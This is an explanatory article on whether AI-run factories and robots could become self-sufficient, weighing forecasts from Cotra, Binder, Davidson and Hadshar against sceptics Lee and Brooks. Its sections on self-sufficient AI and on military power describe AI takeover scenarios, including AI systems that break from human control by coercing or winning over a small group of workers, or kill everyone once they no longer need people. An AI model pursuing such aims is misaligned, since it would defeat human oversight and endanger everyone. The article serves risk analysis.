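# Autonomous factories and robots as a route to physical harm from AI: manipulation, self-repair and human control

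## What an autonomous factory is and what it would have to do

An autonomous factory is a plant in which machines do the work that people do in an ordinary one. In the full sense of the term, machines run the production line, fetch the materials, repair what breaks, alter the product and, in the most ambitious versions, build the next factory. No plant does all of this today. The idea interests people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems still depend on human labour, which people can withdraw. The systems run on chips, the chips need electricity and buildings, and people make and maintain all of these.

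Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, calls the extreme case "self-sufficient AI", meaning a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply and robots, that would keep running and multiplying if all humans died tomorrow. Robots would have to maintain the power grid and the buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Her definition depends on what the machines actually do as well as what they could do, so AI systems able to run power stations might well not meet it if people still ran the stations.

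People hold roughly three views on autonomous factories. Some expect AI-run factories to build, repair and improve their own robots without human help, which would give an AI system physical power that humans could not withdraw. Others think physical work is hard enough to delay this for decades. A third group argues that AI could do serious physical harm without such factories, by using existing machines and people. These views partly overlap. Cotra, for example, takes self-sufficient AI seriously as a near prospect, but also finds it plausible that AI systems could seize control and keep it while still relying on humans for key physical tasks.

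"Physical harm" here ranges from accidents to deliberate attacks and the conditions that would make them more likely. A robot arm can crush a worker who steps into its path, which requires no AI. An AI system might also direct machines, or induce people, to injure others or to wreck the power and water supplies they depend on. The most extreme case is an AI population that could sustain itself without humans. That would not itself be an injury, but it would remove a restraint on killing everyone. As Cotra points out, AI systems that killed every human before they could sustain themselves would bring about their own end too.

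### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a machine that makes copies of itself is older than the industrial robot. By 1948, according to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the early work, the mathematician John von Neumann had the outline of a design. One unit builds whatever a tape describes, another copies the tape, and a third coordinates the two. Given a tape that describes the machine itself, the three units produce a duplicate. The machine uses the tape twice, first as instructions and then as something to copy without interpreting, so the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself. Von Neumann worked this out on an abstract grid of squares, and the first implementation, in software, came only in 1994, as Pesavento reports in *An Implementation of von Neumann’s Self-Reproducing Machine*. Others proposed physical machines. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore described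 an "artificial living plant" that would take its materials from air, water and soil and its energy from sunlight, and would multiply until people harvested it. He thought five to ten years and $50–70 million might be enough if things went well, but seventy years later nobody has built one. In 1957 the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse asked what the simplest workshop was that could grow into a complete industrial plant.

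The most detailed engineering study of the idea was a NASA summer study in 1980. Its report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), describes a design for a factory on the Moon. A 100-ton "seed" would land, unpack itself over a year, and then make its own weight in new machinery every year from lunar soil, using sunlight for power. The team chose the one-year copying time as a working figure and described its numbers for the components as crude estimates to support a proof of principle.

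### What a robot consists of and what steers it

A robot arm has sensors, such as cameras and the encoders that measure the angle of each joint. It also has actuators, which turn energy into motion and are usually electric motors, one in every joint. The arm ends in a gripper or a hand. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) defines the controller as the hardware and software that handle logic and power and that monitor and control the robot's behaviour. Many times a second, the controller reads the sensors, computes the next small movement and drives the motors. Engineers use the word "manipulation" for grasping, moving, joining or reshaping objects.

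Robots that look alike can be controlled in very different ways. A scripted robot repeats movements programmed in advance. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) give the example of an arm made by FANUC that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. If the frame arrived a hand's breadth out of place, a purely scripted arm would make the same movements and miss the joint.

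In teleoperation, a remote operator makes the robot's decisions. The company 1X has shown its humanoid robot, Neo, watering plants in a demonstration that did not appear autonomous to Rivière and Denain. Teleoperation is hard to tell from autonomy on film, which is one reason to treat videos of humanoids with care. ISO classifies teleoperated manipulators as "robotic devices" rather than robots.

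An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses its movements without a person steering it. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm in a warehouse, picks items out of storage pods and stows them in compartments, and it has to hold a book differently from a bag of sweets. A robot can be only partly autonomous. Vulcan calls for a person when it cannot handle an item, and Loki Robotics' cleaning robots, which work shifts in offices and on campuses, needed people to control them remotely in many unusual cases. The large majority of industrial robots in use still follow scripts or are controlled remotely, so the number of installed robots does not show how many are autonomous.

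Many newer autonomous systems rely on a robot foundation model, a neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular robots and tasks. One kind, the vision-language-action model (VLA), turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The training examples often come from teleoperation. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer explains that a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times and developers then train a model on the recordings.

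Common measures of how well such machines work are success rate, interventions and transfer. Success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task. At a 99 per cent success rate, a station that handles one item a minute around the clock still fails about 14 times in 1,440 attempts a day. If the robot cannot recover by itself, a person must help, reset or repair it, which counts as an intervention. Transfer means success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the robot's training data. Rivière and Denain regard the lack of transfer as the main bottleneck, and advise against assuming transfer where nobody has shown it.

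Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average number of hours a machine runs before its hardware breaks down. An MTBF of 10,000 hours is more than a year of continuous running for one machine, but a plant with a thousand such machines would have a breakdown every ten hours on average.

### From ore to a robot joint

Making a single robot part can take a lot of work. The elbow of a robot arm, for example, typically contains an electric motor, gears that reduce speed and increase turning force, bearings, an encoder, often a brake, and a small circuit board.

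The chain begins in mines, with iron ore, copper ore, bauxite for aluminium and rare-earth ores for the strong magnets in compact motors. Smelters and refineries turn these into metals and alloys, and mills turn the metals into sheet, bar and wire. Presses then stamp the motor's core out of thin steel sheet, and winding machines wrap it in insulated copper wire. Other machines press and bake powdered alloy into magnets, cast and mill the housing, and cut, harden and grind the gears to very fine tolerances. The chips on the circuit board come from a semiconductor plant, which has its own long supply chain. Once the parts are made, workers or machines press in the bearings, fit the motor and gears together, test the joint under load, bolt it into the arm, connect the cables and calibrate the encoder so that the controller receives the correct angle.

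Freitas and Gilbreath's lunar factory follows the same order, from mining through feedstock and parts to assembly. The team expected that a factory might have to import a few per cent of its mass as "vitamin parts", possibly including microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which suggests that these are the hardest parts for a factory to make for itself. A robot joint contains all three, if its encoder counts as a precision instrument. Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a production system makes for itself.

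A factory that made such joints with no people would need far more than assembly robots. For the lunar design, the team drew up eleven questions to ask of every version. Only two concern assembly, one of whole machines and one of their larger components. The others cover shaping parts, extracting materials, mining minerals, transporting things, checking them, storing them, repairing equipment, controlling everything by computer and supplying energy. For each task, the team asked whether the system could do it at all, do enough of it and do it fast enough. Any gap requires a new machine, which may open another gap because something has to make and run that machine too.

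Some of this work is easy to overlook because people in ordinary factories do it in passing. Supply means getting the right material to the right machine at the right time. The lunar design places depots between the stages so that a stoppage in one does not immediately halt the next. Set-up means changing the tools, clamps and programs for a new product. Inspection has to catch a bad part before it goes into a machine that will make more parts. When something jams, the factory has to detect the fault, find its cause and clear the mess, often in a situation that no programmer foresaw. Maintenance means replacing lubricants, belts and cutting edges before they fail. Redesign is needed when a part proves too weak or a material runs short. The energy supply has to grow with the factory, so in one version of the lunar design every unit also makes solar panels for the units it builds.

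The team estimated that in a seed of about 100 tons, the robots at the assembly stations would weigh between 83 and 1,150 kilograms, compared with 15 to 76 tons for the chemical plant and 22 tons for the roof of solar cells. A factory on Earth would look quite different because it can buy steel and electricity, but other plants then have to produce them, and it still matters who runs those plants.

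### Working unattended, repairing, redesigning, reproducing

Four abilities matter for judging what an AI system could do without people: working unattended, repairing, redesigning and reproducing. A system can have one without the others, but talk of "self-running" or "self-building" factories often treats several abilities as one. Freitas and Gilbreath already distinguished production, in which a machine turns inputs into outputs and stays as it was, from replication, growth, evolution and repair.

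Working unattended is the least demanding requirement, because the machines don't need to understand, repair or copy anything. The scripted welding arm can run through the night if frames keep coming. A lights-out factory, which runs for long periods with nobody on the production floor, may consist largely of similar machines. When a gearbox wears out, a technician comes in the morning to fix it.

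Repair restores lost function without changing the number or design of the machines. Robots that replaced worn motors with spares from a human-run supplier would be repairing without reproducing. Conversely, von Neumann's theoretical machine on a grid could copy itself but had no system for self-maintenance. It also could not read the state of another machine it came across, which severely limited any attempt to repair one. A machine needs a plan and parts to build something, but to repair a damaged object it must also find out how that object differs from the plan.

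Redesign changes what kind of machine gets built. Software can do this without any physical work, for example by improving the design of a gripper that human machinists then make. Moore wanted his artificial plants to reproduce without being redesigned, and advised against giving them any ability to evolve "lest [they] take on undesirable characteristics".

Reproduction is the hardest of the four to define, because it depends on how much the machine receives ready-made. Freitas and Gilbreath imagine a row of robots that are complete except that all but the first lack a fuse. The first robot picks a fuse off a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, and has in a sense reproduced. They conclude that reproduction is a matter of degree, and their proposed programme of demonstrations can serve as a scale. In the first phase, a robot assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the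 copy must then do the same. In the second, the robot also makes other useful products. In the third, it receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots, so it must also make its parts and the machines that make them. In the last, it receives only ores and soil. Companies that announce robots building robots have usually reached some part of the first phase.

Reproduction also does not imply autonomy. The lunar factory could copy itself while workers on Earth steered it by remote control, and the team notes that machine economies that include people can replicate too. The existing world economy does this, making every kind of machine it contains with human labor at a great many steps.

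Self-sufficient AI in Cotra's sense would need all four abilities at once, and a weakness in one would limit the others. Suppose a factory takes time T to build a copy of itself and runs for time L before an unrepairable fault stops it. If it builds copies one after another, it leaves about L/T of them, so the number of factories grows only if L/T is greater than one. The lunar design takes one year to copy itself, so a factory that lasted ten months would leave no copies, and one that lasted five years would leave five. Repair raises L but takes robots away from building the next copy.

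## The case that robot factories could multiply without people

The NASA team chose one year as a working figure for how long the lunar factory takes to copy itself. Two later estimates for industry on Earth, based on economic data, also come out near one year. One comes from Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, the other from Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Both start from the observation that machines can make more machines but no factory makes workers, so the supply of labour limits how fast industry can expand. If AI systems could do the mental work and robots the physical work, factories could make their own workforce, and output could compound until something else ran short. The estimates are not fully independent, since Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with pointing them to one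 of the methods they used.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar call this kind of growth an "industrial explosion" in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper they describe as a rough research note. They expect it to begin after an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in AI capabilities once AI automates AI research. It would come later because physical work leaves fewer records for AI to learn from than office work does, and a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train.

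In the first stage, AI directs human workers, so no new robots are needed. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems watch what they do, advise each of them in real time and coordinate whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold, and they suggest in a summary of *The Industrial Explosion* that the increase could take only a few years.

The tenfold figure is the product of three rough factors. Workers become about twice as productive, an estimate based on the best workers in a firm, who produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Better organisation multiplies output by about three, which is the gap between top firms and average ones. The number of manual workers also doubles as office workers change jobs, which brings the total to twelve, rounded to ten. The factor of three looks generous. In Part 3 of the technical series *The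 AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder cites US statistics in which a plant at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. He counts only about a third of such gaps as closable by AI. Replacing the three with that figure would make the product nearer five than ten.

In the next stage, Davidson and Hadshar picture many fully autonomous robot factories, each producing parts for machines that produce parts for other machines, so that the factories can reproduce only as a group. They measure the speed by the doubling time, which is how long the world's stock of robots takes to double. The most recent doubling took six years. They estimate that a doubling would take about one year with today's physical technology and abundant AI labour to control the machines.

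They reach this figure in two ways. The first starts with US manufacturing, which in 2022 produced value equal to a little under half the value of its buildings and equipment. This suggests that such capital could reproduce itself in about two years, and capable AI management might then cut the time by a factor of two to four. The second starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night at twice the average worker's pace. It would replace six workers paid $40,000 a year each and pay for itself in five months. Building new factories costs more than renting space in old ones, and building them quickly adds to the cost, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Savings on human engineers and managers bring it back to about one year.

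So the one-year figure depends heavily on gains from AI management that nobody has observed. The note is also inconsistent about the figure, since its appendix ends by giving "a few years" as the likely initial doubling time.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to shrink as production grows, because manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. They expect, based on other industries, that the stock of robots will double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the number is three and the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take half a year each and the three after that take a quarter of a year each. The total time stays under six years however many doublings follow, so only a physical limit can end the growth in this calculation. But they have no trustworthy cost data for robots, and a single part that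 failed to get cheaper could hold back everything else.

The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones, and Davidson and Hadshar expect the same of machines. They take days or weeks as the limit on how fast robots might eventually double in number, because fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that complex things can reproduce this fast. It remains an open question whether anyone can design small machines that also rebuild steelworks and chip plants, but the one-year estimate does not depend on the answer.

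### Cotra's forecast of self-sufficient AI

Davidson and Hadshar estimate speeds but give no dates. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra wrote in *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) that the AI population described earlier, which could survive and grow if every human died, might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

In an interview recorded in October 2025, Ajeya Cotra said she expects AI systems to beat the best human experts at every remote computer task in the early 2030s (Wiblin, 2026, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan*). Such systems could direct human workers to build robots for them. She thinks that within another year or two they could run chip factories, do repairs and gather raw materials without human labour.

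Cotra expects this to happen fast because she thinks robots' software is worse than their hardware. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she points out that companies already make thousands of humanoid robots, but that the robots are of little use. If software is what they lack, better AI would already have many robots to operate. She expects developers to train general-purpose robot software on a broad range of physical tasks, much as they trained language models on a broad range of text. She expects this software to handle the odd jobs that nobody would automate one by one.

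She also expects companies to automate physical work while they are still improving the software. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, can supply, so anyone who could automate building and running chip plants would profit. In her Planned Obsolescence post, she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist. She allows that very capable AI might instead skip robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

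She did not use a model to produce her dates, which rest mostly on her belief about robots' brains and bodies. She acknowledges this, saying that the state of robot hands is debated within robotics and that she would want to see a curve of how fast they are improving. Lee, who thinks robots' bodies are inadequate as well as their brains, puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at less than 10 per cent.

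### Binder's calculation

In the August essay *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) asks what would follow if the software problem were solved. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. He says current systems are not close to it.

The assumption covers only cognitive work, so Binder has to argue that capable robots would follow. He reasons that an AI system that could do every remote job would already have mastered real-time control and spatial reasoning. In his view, the hardware lacked a competent controller that cost less than a person. Operators have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, surgeons have operated through machines, and amputees farm and weld with a split hook that has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. These examples show that a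 skilled controller can do difficult work with crude hardware. They are weak evidence about speed or cost because, as Binder notes, remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present.

The calculation starts from US government tables for 2017 that show what each of 402 industries bought from all the others, such as how much electricity and ore went into aluminium and how much aluminium went into aircraft. Companion tables list each industry's machines and buildings, and how fast these wear out. Binder keeps the 398 industries whose products he can match to a single industry, and adds one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the technical details.

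He then replaces the workers with computing and robots. Each industry buys computing in proportion to its whole wage bill and robots in proportion to the part of it that pays for physical work. Households receive nothing, so every product has one of three uses: other industries use it up, it replaces worn-out equipment, or it becomes new equipment. In symbols, *x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*. Here *x* lists the output of every industry, *A* the materials and services needed per dollar of output, *D* the yearly replacements, *B* the stock of equipment needed, and *g* the growth rate. John von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying machine on a grid, worked out how to find the largest *g* at which all industries can grow at the same rate. In the economy that achieves it, construction makes up about a fifth of output and machinery 17 per cent, compared with 5 and 1 per cent in the United States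 now.

In a simplified economy with one industry, each unit of capital produces 0.8 units of output a year after subtracting the materials and energy it uses. Of this, 0.1 replaces capital that wears out, and the remaining 0.7 becomes new capital. Capital therefore grows at a rate of 0.7 a year and, with continuous compounding, doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.7 years, or about one year.

The same example helps explain why real economies grow so much more slowly. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If they consumed four-fifths of the 0.8, only 0.16 would be left, of which replacement would use 0.1, and capital would take between eleven and twelve years to double. Binder argues that people have no reason to invest much more today, since there would be nobody to staff the extra factories. Robots that could staff them would give people a reason to invest more.

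The figures for wear come from the ages at which firms now retire equipment that human technicians maintain. Binder's argument therefore depends on the robots being as good at maintenance as the people they replace.

### What a robot worker would have to earn

Binder argues that machine labour would be cheap, using the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour. The robot would save $720 a day and pay for itself in 42 days.

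This robot works at human speed and never stops. If it instead ran 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed, it would do the equivalent of five hours of human work a day, worth $150, and take 200 days to pay for itself. Repairs and supervision costing $50 a day would raise that to 300 days. A factory owner might still buy the robot if it lasted several years, but even without those extra costs, the equivalent of an hour of human work would cost nearly five times as much as in Binder's version.

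Binder claims in his essay that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly. The tables in his series suggest a larger effect. With plants running as they do now, such a rise lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1. The economy would still grow far faster than any has before, but only a little over half as fast as it would without the rise.

### Delays, consumption and the start from today's economy

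The figure of about one year leaves out the wait for new factories and assumes that nobody consumes anything. With construction delays, Binder's essay puts the doubling time at well under two years. If owners reinvest only half of output, it gives 20 months. The technical series adds the obstacles one on top of another. Its growth rates correspond to these doubling times, in years:

| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night |
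|---|---|---|
| Free labour, all output reinvested | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Adding the cost of robots and chips | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Adding costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Adding delays for buildings and equipment | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Adding household consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The last row uses an illustrative savings rule that cuts growth roughly in half. The essay's figure of 20 months is close to double the 0.9 years in the second row, so it seems to leave out delays and more expensive energy. An estimate that counts all the obstacles at once would be about two to three years.

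A delay reduces growth more in a faster-growing economy, because capital tied up on a building site could have been multiplying elsewhere. In the one-industry example, if new capital takes half a year to enter service, the growth rate satisfies *g* = 0.8*e*^(−0.5*g*) − 0.1. This gives a growth rate of about 0.52, and the doubling time rises from 12 months to 16, or to 26 with a two-year wait. Binder assumes average waits of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Most factories now take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder halves the construction time because builders don't tie up all the materials from the first day.

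Raw materials other than oil hardly affect the result, since mining is only about 1 per cent of output. Building four times today's capital stock would largely exhaust oil reserves. An economy that ran on nuclear power or on solar panels with batteries would double in about a year and a half, even with plants working day and night. The solar figure assumes four hours of battery storage, and in the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion* Binder agreed with a reader that this is not enough.

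Other changes would speed up growth. Firms in 2017 chose production methods to suit expensive human workers. Without people, a plant needs no offices or payroll department. It could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, or return to older methods that needed more labour and less machinery. Binder gives the example of a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers, which would be a better choice than a modern mill with five workers and far more equipment if labour cost next to nothing. In Part 3 of the series, he estimates that such changes could cut the doubling time to four to eight months, before any allowance for consumption. He describes the estimate as a grab bag of effects, some very uncertain.

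All these figures describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from today's American economy, which has many shops and hospitals but few makers of machine tools, and holds household consumption at its present level. In its model, machinery output doubles within months. Energy production, which Binder considers the best single measure of the economy's size, takes about four years to double and about two more to double again. If plants run day and night, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year, though this depends on how quickly manufacturers can expand output. Cotra guesses that an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of robot bodies, so in this model a shortage of robots would not limit it for long.

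However, averages can hide a shortage. One reader of the series suggested that advanced chips would be the bottleneck because their production is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required, but granted that his tables might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. If only one company makes a machine, a shortage of it can stop production even when the machine accounts for little of the total cost.

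### Tasks that resist automation, and laws that forbid it

Binder's model assumes that every task is automated, but a few might still need people. He replies that workers freed from the other tasks could do these. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the whole workforce could move to those tasks and support twenty times the output, a little over four doublings, before labour ran short. He expects someone to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

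The arithmetic is right if workers can move to the remaining task, but not if that task needs a rare skill or is scattered across mines and repair sites where few people live. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary economics paper, argues more generally that such "weak links" limit explosive growth. Binder also doesn't mention that an economy that has grown twentyfold with people doing one task out of twenty would still stop if those people walked out. It would be enormously productive but not self-sufficient in Cotra's sense.

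Governments might also ban the robots. Binder accepts that regulation will slow their spread but thinks stopping them entirely is very hard. If one American state banned them, builders would move to another. If the United States didn't build them, China would gain a far larger industrial base, and even an agreement between the two would have to cover every other country. He expects that some government would eventually allow them for the profits.

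This assumes that a willing country could get what it needs. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson points out that no country can make every essential product, and that none could make advanced chips alone without a large short-term loss of output. A few supplier countries could therefore delay a defector for years if they acted together. Davidson doubts that they would easily do so, because companies compete to sell abroad, spies and hackers are hard to stop, and a buyer can take a robot apart to learn how it works.

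Even if all of Binder's replies hold, they establish a conditional claim. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), and recommended Binder's essay remarked that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give little indication of how likely it is. Binder comes close to agreeing when he writes that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right.

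### Military power and loss of control

Binder worries most about the political and military effects of this growth. Factories that can make robots can also make drones and shells, and an automated country would need no defence workers and fewer and fewer soldiers. He notes that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. With the slower doubling time of 2.2 years, it means a little under twice the production, which is still a large advantage between rivals of similar size. The same machines would weaken citizens' control over their governments, because rulers who need neither taxpayers nor soldiers can ignore them, as some oil-rich rulers already do.

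Davidson also asks whether one country could dominate the world without fighting. Economies that double at the same steady pace keep their relative sizes, but if growth keeps accelerating as an economy gets bigger, a country or trading bloc with more than half of world output could pull away until it produced nearly everything. He thinks this would take a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to keep technology from spreading. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, he and the philosopher Will MacAskill also discuss whether authoritarian states might lose the race to build AGI but still win the industrial race.

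A robot army is dangerous even if it follows orders, because the people who command it could use it to do harm. If people lost control of AI systems that had their own aims, those systems would have many more machines and factories to use. Davidson and Hadshar write that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI control of new physical infrastructure, so faster industrial growth could bring a takeover sooner.

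Cotra ties the danger to how many people AI systems still depend on. She guesses that the number today is tens of millions of workers, and has called for someone to map the supply chain and track how the number falls. If it fell to thousands or hundreds, AI systems that wanted to break away from human control could rely on a small group of people they had coerced or won over, well before robots could do everything.

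## The case that physical work will take decades to automate

Binder's doubling times apply once robots can do what human workers do, including maintenance. Timothy B. Lee expects that to take a long time. In a debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, he said that twenty years was the earliest that sounded plausible to him. His median is fifty years, or about 2076, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. He admitted that it was hard to put a number on it, and he based his figures on an intuition he formed while writing about self-driving cars and delivery robots.

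### Why Lee expects robots to spread slowly

Six years before the debate, Lee visited a university campus to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Although Starship has grown a great deal since, its robots are still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects that the robots needed more engineering to become reliable, that people had to maintain them, and that the margins were thin. The example shows that a working robot can spread slowly, but it doesn't identify the obstacle. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that the financial case for automating a chip plant is much stronger.

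Lee thinks humanoids have further to go, because nobody has yet built one with human-like hands, low running costs and a long working life. He expects that going from a suitable prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots will take another ten to twenty years.

He also thinks companies will have little reason to remove the last people from a job. A simple machine bolted to the floor can often do 90 per cent of a task more cheaply than a humanoid, if someone puts a box of parts next to it. Lee expects automation to reach 95 or 99 per cent of many jobs and then to expand while people still do the rest. Those people have to be where the work is, which may be a mine in Chile, a telephone pole or a crawl space under a building. He guesses that an AI population would need tens of millions of them, even if AI made all the decisions and told each worker what to do.

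Much of what workers know is also tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know, for example, which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replied that companies would train AI on this knowledge because it is valuable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her first point identifies a weakness in the thought experiment, since gradual automation would leave time to record what the specialists know. But knowledge that is hard to write down may also be hard to turn into training data, and neither had evidence of how much of it anyone has captured.

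Lee said he would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even ones with mediocre hands, as a sign that he was wrong. If robotics progressed rapidly but there were still few humanoids, that would suggest to him that people were keeping an essential role.

### From the laboratory to the customer

Lee's figure of ten to twenty years resembles a rule proposed by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist with much more practical experience. Brooks built humanoids at MIT, and his companies have sold the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, he estimates that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9 per cent of the time, and another ten years for each further nine.

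The station in the earlier example, which handles one item a minute, would fail once or twice a day at 99.9 per cent reliability, about once a week at 99.99 per cent and about once every ten weeks at 99.999 per cent. By Brooks's rule, robots would reach these levels roughly ten, twenty and thirty years after the demonstration. The first level might be acceptable in a factory with a technician on duty, but a plant with nobody to call would need something closer to the third, or robots that can recover from their own failures.

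Brooks attributes the delay to the difference between demonstrating a robot and selling one. In a laboratory, graduate students help the robot through its task, and a video need not show how many attempts it took. A customer's robot has to succeed on the 8,354th attempt with no engineer nearby, so its makers must first find out where the method fails and then build safeguards against each failure.

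In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks added that people confuse the speed of research with the speed of adoption. After a breakthrough, laboratories may announce improvements every six months, but hardware takes decades to spread, and the technologies that reshaped the world economy needed more than fifty years of large-scale use to do so. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks writes that one of his own contributions, to a field now central to drones and mobile robots, took thirty years to start becoming practical.

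Brooks draws these rules of thumb from a long career and supports them with examples rather than a systematic count. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) also reports a case that went faster than he foresaw. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, which he calculates as growth of 38 per cent a year. At that rate the total doubles in a little over two years, about as fast as output does in Binder's slower cases. The example shows that the use of complex hardware can grow quickly once it works, although one company's running total of launches is much easier to double than an economy.

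### Why Brooks doubts that humanoids will learn dexterity

Brooks also thinks that the leading humanoid companies are using a method that won't work. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that when machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, people had already put the signal into a form that preserved what mattered, even though the systems seemed to learn everything from raw data. Speech recognition uses ways of dividing up sound that grew out of telephone engineering. Image recognition keeps neighbouring pixels together and looks for the same pattern everywhere. Language models learn from writing, which people invented to carry language across distance and time. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, store and play back touch.

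Human hands rely heavily on touch and have about 17,000 sensitive pressure receptors, about 1,000 of them at each fingertip. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles and takes four times as long. Videos don't record touch, but when Brooks wrote in September 2025, the humanoid robot makers Figure and Tesla were planning to teach their robots from videos of people's hands.

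Brooks also objects to what the robots learn. Most systems learn a policy, a rule that turns the current sensor readings directly into the next movement. People seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, so he thinks a dexterous robot would have to learn both the plan and the adjustments. Hands are another problem, because nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. Most robots still have a version of the two-fingered gripper developed in the mid-1960s.

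Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. In his 2026 scorecard he predicts that the dexterity of robots in use may improve markedly but will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. Scientific American contrasts his view with that of Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, who said in March 2025 that a solution was a few years away. Both men have a commercial interest in the answer. Nvidia sells chips for AI, while Brooks's current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has met investors who asked why it wasn't building humanoids.

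Readers of the essay raised good objections. One pointed out that a person who learned a task with touch will struggle without it, but a machine could learn the task from other signals from the start. Brooks answered that he was only arguing against relying on ordinary cameras, so part of his criticism doesn't apply to a company that adds force and touch sensors. Another reader noted that language models became fluent without access to the things that words refer to, which sceptics had thought impossible. The essay suggests the reply that text is already a record of language, whereas video isn't a record of touch.

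When another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who works as a law clerk, Brooks replied that her dexterity falls well short of what factory work requires. He may be right about many factory jobs, but Binder's example of amputees who weld with a hook suggests that some skilled manual work is an exception.

Brooks's essay cites fifteen household tasks, set by the roboticist Benjie Holson, to illustrate what robots could not do. About three and a half months after Holson published them, the company Physical Intelligence showed robots doing ten, though with a success rate of only 52 per cent, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026), for which Lee also writes. Demonstrations are therefore advancing faster than the essay might suggest, but these results don't test Brooks's dated prediction, which concerns profitable deployment.

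### What happened to self-driving cars

In a blog post that Understanding AI quotes, the roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins compare robot learning today to self-driving cars in 2015. That year Chris Urmson, who led the Google project that became Waymo, had a son who would be old enough to drive in four and a half years. Urmson said his team was committed to making sure the boy never got a licence. In 2016 Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021, and the president of the taxi service Lyft predicted that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years.

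None of this happened on time. In 2026 Waymo runs driverless taxis in 11 cities, but nobody can yet buy a fully self-driving car. Brooks puts the number of vehicles that Waymo may operate in San Francisco at about 4,000, a tiny fraction of the cars in the city.

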